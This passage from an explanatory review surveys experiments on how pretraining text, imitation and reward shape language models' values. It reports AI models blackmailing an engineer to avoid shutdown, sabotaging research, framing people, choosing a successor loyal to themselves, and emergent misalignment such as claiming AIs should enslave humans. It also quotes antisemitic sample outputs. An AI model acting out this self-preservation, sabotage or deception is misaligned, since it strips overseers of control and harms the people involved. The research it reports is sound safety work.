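Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their method with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions then train the first. The language model doesn't need to want approval beforehand, because the training algorithm directly changes the network to make highly rated answers more likely. Developers can therefore shape what a model does without finding an equivalent of the infant's pleasure in a smile.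 But like the learner that moved in loops, a model trained this way could come to pursue whatever the reward model scores highly instead of what the raters cared about.

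## Training experiments on whether data can instil values

Moral benchmarks measure a trained model's knowledge of values. To find out what makes a model act on them, researchers have to change its training and see whether its behaviour changes. They have varied the pretraining text, the examples that models learn to imitate in post-training, and the rewards.

### Models that have read only old books

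If a model learns its values from its training text, a model trained only on old text should have old-fashioned values. Several groups have trained such models. One of the largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931.

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared talkie's moral verdicts with those of GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model. They turned each of twelve questions from long-running opinion surveys into an unfinished sentence. One was about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her. The model completed the sentence with a one-word verdict and then gave a reason. They repeated this 25 times per sentence and generally kept the side the model took most often.

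The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. Talkie called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Yakura and colleagues report that the model that supplied the verdicts had no instruction tuning, so the verdicts come from predicting text, without any reward.

The models' disagreement on ten of the twelve questions overstates how far they disagree in general, because the researchers chose contested questions, some of them because public opinion had moved a long way. GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in more than its training text. It is a commercial model that has been through post-training, and it declined to take a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so the researchers made it pick one of two. Talkie's makers also released a model with the same design, trained on modern web text. Comparing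 that model with talkie would isolate the effect of the text, and Yakura and colleagues recommend doing so as a next step.

Talkie's verdicts matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of the eight Gallup questions, where tossing a coin would match about four. This is a weak test of how well the model represents its period, because the polls date from 1936 to 1969 and the people polled were not the people whose writing survives in libraries. Participants who talked to the model noticed that it endorsed equality in the abstract while judging particular groups harshly.

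*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes small models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish printed before 1918, shows more directly how a model reproduces the prejudices in its text. Given the prompt "The Jewish question in Galicia", two models continued it as a newspaper column. One wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the other invented statistics about foreign Jews. Given a neutral opening for a news item, the larger model wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, but they fit the earlier point about crime novels. The models can write what an antisemitic columnist would write, and nothing in their training makes them prefer his opinions to anyone else's.

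Keeping such a model in its period through post-training is difficult. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, warn that feedback from a modern AI introduces modern habits. They trained a model on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, and in post-training they accepted only answers whose words came from a historical source passage or a short list of words such as *the*. They found that the model was surprised by events after 1913, but they did not test what it approved of.

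The historical models are therefore evidence that the verdicts a model states reflect the text it was trained on. None of these experiments put a model in a situation where it had to act.

### Adding text about well-behaved machines

Web text contains many stories and arguments in which an AI deceives people or seizes power. A model trained on this text and then told that it is an AI assistant might behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens.

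The researchers trained the first model on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the text. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents written by language models. One model's extra documents described AIs that misbehave when the stakes are high, and the other's described AIs that consider misbehaving and decide against it. The documents took the form of news reports, research papers, science fiction and plot summaries.

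Tice and colleagues then put the models in 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

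| Training text | Scenarios covered by the extra documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random choices would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had little inclination either way. Documents about bad AIs made it slightly worse, and only in the scenarios they covered. Documents about good AIs improved it much more, and the improvement carried over fully to the held-back scenarios. They also worked better than removing text about AI, perhaps because a model that has never read about an AI in a difficult position has nothing to base its choice on.

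This qualifies the earlier point that learning to predict a crime novel favours neither the murderer's outlook nor the detective's. If nearly all the AIs described in a network's training data behave like the detective, and the prompt identifies the network as an AI, it will write the detective's part. Text can favour one set of values if it describes a type of character consistently and developers then have the model play that character.

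Each scenario covered by the documents had about 2,800 documents of its own, so the result for those scenarios concerns behaviour in very familiar cases. The held-out scenarios were new, but they had the same two-option format and also concerned the dangers of advanced AI. Choosing the better of two described actions is also closer to knowing what a good AI would do than to doing it. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they measured inclinations, because their models were too weak to carry out long tasks. They trained each model only once.

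These results involved no reward, and post-training did not erase them in the next experiment. All four models received the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about good AIs chose the bad action in 9% of the covered scenarios, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read about bad AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one, possibly because a network that already represents bad behaviour clearly is easier to train out of it.

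The extra documents worked nearly as well when they were added only near the end of pretraining. After post-training, models that had read about good AIs throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had read such documents only in the last 1% of pretraining. Average scores on general tests of ability fell by two to four points. Adding these documents during pretraining therefore takes little extra training and only slightly reduces general ability, but whether it would work on much larger models, or on models that can act over many steps, is an open question.

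### How reward changes what a model already does

In the ideal case, training by reward has a simple result, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*:

**new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)**

The old probability comes from the model before this stage, and β determines how much the reward counts compared with staying close to that model. The formula has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with the earlier model as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence. Suppose a model is ten times as likely to flatter someone as to tell an unwelcome truth, and the truth earns one more point of reward. If β is 1, the odds of flattery over truth fall from ten to one to about 3.7 to one. If β is 5, the model tells the truth about 15 times as often as it flatters. Real training only approximates this,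 but the formula shows why both pretraining and reward affect the outcome, and why a small difference in reward can decide it when β is large.

Christian and colleagues showed that the reward also depends on pretraining. A reward model usually starts out as a language model. They took ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Then they compared the scores of words about agency, such as *success*, with those of words about communion (psychologists' term for closeness to others), such as *love* and *family*.

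Reward models built on Llama ranked words about agency higher than reward models built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked words about communion higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same ratings, the one built on Gemma preferred variations of *love* and the one built on Llama preferred variations of *freedom*. The differences are moderate. On average, the Llama models' ten highest-scoring answers included more words about communion (3.7) than about agency (2.3), while the Gemma models' included five about communion and none about agency.

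The researchers found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any post-training. They then trained their own reward models on identical ratings, starting from small versions of Llama and Gemma. The gap between the two was widest at the start and took about 100,000 comparisons between answers to become small. When they started from Qwen, a Chinese model family, the gap remained even after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though its method was designed to preserve the original model's abilities.

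This experiment shows that the teacher, here a reward model, adds values of its own. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner went wrong when its internal model of the caregiver had too little feedback to learn from. A reward model also has gaps in its feedback, and it fills them with what it learned in pretraining. The reward-model experiment cannot show which texts caused the difference, because Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as pretraining data. It also does not measure conduct, since the reward models only scored single words.

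### Honesty against kindness

Acting on values often means giving up some of one value for another. *Inside you are many wolves* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured one such trade-off during post-training. The model reads about someone who bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The expert privately gives it, say, one star out of five. The model chooses what the expert would say from eight options: *terrible*, *bad*, *good*, *amazing*, and each of these with *not* in front. In other versions of the task, the model chooses as the speaker itself.

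From the answers, they estimated three weights in a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech. In this formula, the value of a remark is a weighted sum of three things:

- how accurately it tells the listener the truth,
- how good the truth it conveys would make the listener feel,
- how well it presents the speaker as someone who strikes a particular balance between the two.

People who want to be both kind and informative about a bad cake tend to say something like *not amazing*, which the formula explains as a compromise between the three.

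The researchers trained two models, Qwen with 7 billion parameters and Llama with 8 billion, in all eight combinations of model, feedback set and training method. They repeated the test at regular points during training. As one would expect, training on feedback that emphasised being helpful and harmless made the models put more weight on the listener's feelings. Training on feedback that covered a wider range of instructions made them put more weight on the truth. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training.

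But even after training on the same feedback, Qwen consistently put more weight on the truth than Llama did. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the choice of starting model and its pretraining may matter more than the choice of feedback or method. Their caution is justified, because both models had already been through their makers' own post-training, which could explain the lasting difference. The researchers also trained on each set of feedback for only one pass, and longer training might have reduced the difference.

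The test covers conduct only narrowly, as the choice of a phrase in a simple, familiar kind of situation. It shows reward adjusting the weight of values the model already had, not supplying a new one.

### When training on one side erases the other

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used much more one-sided training. They took questions about everyday decisions from a collection in which each question has two answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. For each side of the six differences, they trained a separate copy of a model to prefer that side's answers. They used GPT-4.1 mini, Llama and Gemma, and three post-training methods: imitating the chosen answers, learning from a reward model, and learning directly from preferences. They excluded all questions about work and family from the training.

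After narrow training on multiple-choice questions, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those on other topics such as work and family. They also increasingly took that side when asked to answer in their own words, without options, even if they had originally leaned the other way. Training had the same effect with or without a reward model.

The models also became worse at following instructions to answer from the opposite side. Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models were refusing or unable to do this by describing one side and asking which of two answers expressed it, without asking the models to agree. In most cases where a model no longer followed the instruction, it could no longer recognise the matching answer either. Training it only to recognise the two sides restored much of its ability to argue for the opposite side, while its default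 answers mostly stayed the same.

This result complicates the distinction between knowing a value and holding it. A person can usually describe a view she rejects, but strong training towards one view damaged these models' knowledge of the other. Knowing and holding were still separate enough for the researchers to repair that knowledge without changing the view the models held. The questions had no right answer and nothing was at stake, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the models would keep the trained view when tempted to abandon it.

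### Advice, principles and stories

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that leading models from several companies sometimes behaved in seriously harmful ways in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model working as an email assistant might learn that an engineer who was about to shut it down was having an affair, and threaten to expose him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated which kinds of training prevent such behaviour.

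The researchers think the model misbehaved because of a gap in its training. Nearly all of the earlier safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of conversations, while the dilemmas required the model to act by itself, using tools such as email. They think that in this unfamiliar situation the model fell back on its pretraining, where stories that begin this way usually end badly. Claude behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had another name, which suggests that the safety training had tied good conduct to the character called Claude.

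The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of cases in which an AI did the right thing in situations similar to the tests, then compared this with training on other material. The table shows how often, on average, the model misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misconduct |
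|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar cases in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more cases | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice row is the most interesting. In those conversations, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting round supervision, and Claude gave thoughtful advice. The tests put the AI itself in the dilemma and let it act. Although the training resembled the tests very little, it worked as well as 28 times as much text about cases like those in the tests.

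Training on the advice also carried over better to an automated audit for many other kinds of misconduct, where training on cases similar to the test had not improved results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models trained without them. Training on cases like the test can therefore stop the tested behaviour while leaving a broader problem that the test no longer detects.

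The quality of the reasons mattered more than the good behaviour itself. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

The researchers also tried teaching the constitution directly, by training a base model on documents about it and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories showed what the character was thinking and how it dealt with criticism or difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In this experiment, the models that remembered the constitution best also tended to blackmail least. But the link between knowing the principles and acting on them was incomplete, as models gave different answers when asked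 what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

None of this training used rewards. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward harmless behaviour, and the models that had studied the constitution kept their advantage. The model that had not studied it also behaved better during this stage. Rewards were less useful in situations they had not been designed for. When the researchers used the company's reward model to select good examples of similar cases, the training worked even less well than in the table's second row, probably because the reward model was poor at assessing how an AI should act in those cases.

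Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing that text can change how a model behaves in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the dilemmas are fictional, that a score of zero on them does not rule out misconduct elsewhere, and that the methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating. Anthropic was also testing its own models and methods, and other companies might get different results.

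Training a language model on advice can change how it acts, even though a person can give excellent advice and ignore it. A language model acts by playing a character, and a character who gives honest, careful advice is unlikely to blackmail an engineer. On this reading, training on advice changes the model's representation of the assistant's character, much as Tice and colleagues' documents did, and its conduct follows from that representation.

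### Bad conduct spreads too

The same tendency can spread bad conduct. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as malicious advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. They called this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training examples contained the same code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class.

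The comparison with the security class shows that the model learned from both the code and the apparent motive behind it. The training affected its conduct in new situations, again without any reward, since the model only imitated examples. According to Tice and colleagues, later work has found that emergent misalignment can also appear in realistic post-training. They tried to prevent it by adding documents about good AIs to pretraining, and failed. Good values from pretraining can therefore survive ordinary post-training but be overridden by a small amount of training on bad examples.

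None of the experiments described so far covers the case Byrnes fears, in which a system trained on results learns to avoid getting caught instead of learning not to lie. In Anthropic's experiments, the rewards favoured the desired conduct.

Good conduct does not always generalise so easily. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on cases like the test did little to improve its conduct in other situations. They succeeded with training that gave reasons or described a whole character.

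No theory yet predicts which lessons a model will generalise. A few thousand samples of insecure code changed a model's answers about human slavery, while thousands of examples of an AI declining to commit blackmail barely reduced blackmail. A Bayesian explanation is that a malicious character may be much more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code, whereas a good AI, a timid one and one that missed the opportunity would all decline to commit blackmail. Examples that include reasons rule out more of these explanations for declining. This would account for the pattern, but nobody has tested it by measuring the probabilities.

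### No child-sized test of values

None of these experiments uses the design that researchers use for grammar, where a network reads only as much as a child hears. Talkie read 260 billion tokens, and Tice and colleagues' models read about twice as many. Even the Polish models trained on 3.1 billion words, which would take a child more than 400 years to hear at 7 million words a year. Proskurina and colleagues did train tiny networks on 10 million words, but they tested whether the networks recognised moral judgements, not how the networks behaved.

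The most effective training, however, used little data. The 3 million tokens of advice that improved Claude's conduct come to a little over 2 million words, which a child might hear in a year or less. But the model had already been trained on far more text than any person could read, and had learned what blackmail is, why it is wrong and how a decent adviser talks. A child knows much less of this when her parents first tell her off, but she already minds their disapproval. The experiment therefore can't show how much prior knowledge or concern for approval a learner needs.

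A closer counterpart to the grammar tests would train a model on 10 to 100 million words with some of the moral evidence removed, such as explicit verdicts on cruelty, as Yang and colleagues removed the crucial questions. Tice and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale by removing most discussion of AI. Conduct would be hard to measure, because their models, with 6.9 billion parameters, were already too weak for realistic tasks, and a network trained on a child's input would be far weaker. Researchers would need a much simpler setting, perhaps one like Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid, where a learner can help another character or leave it stuck behind a boulder. They could then separately vary what the learner reads and what it is rewarded for.
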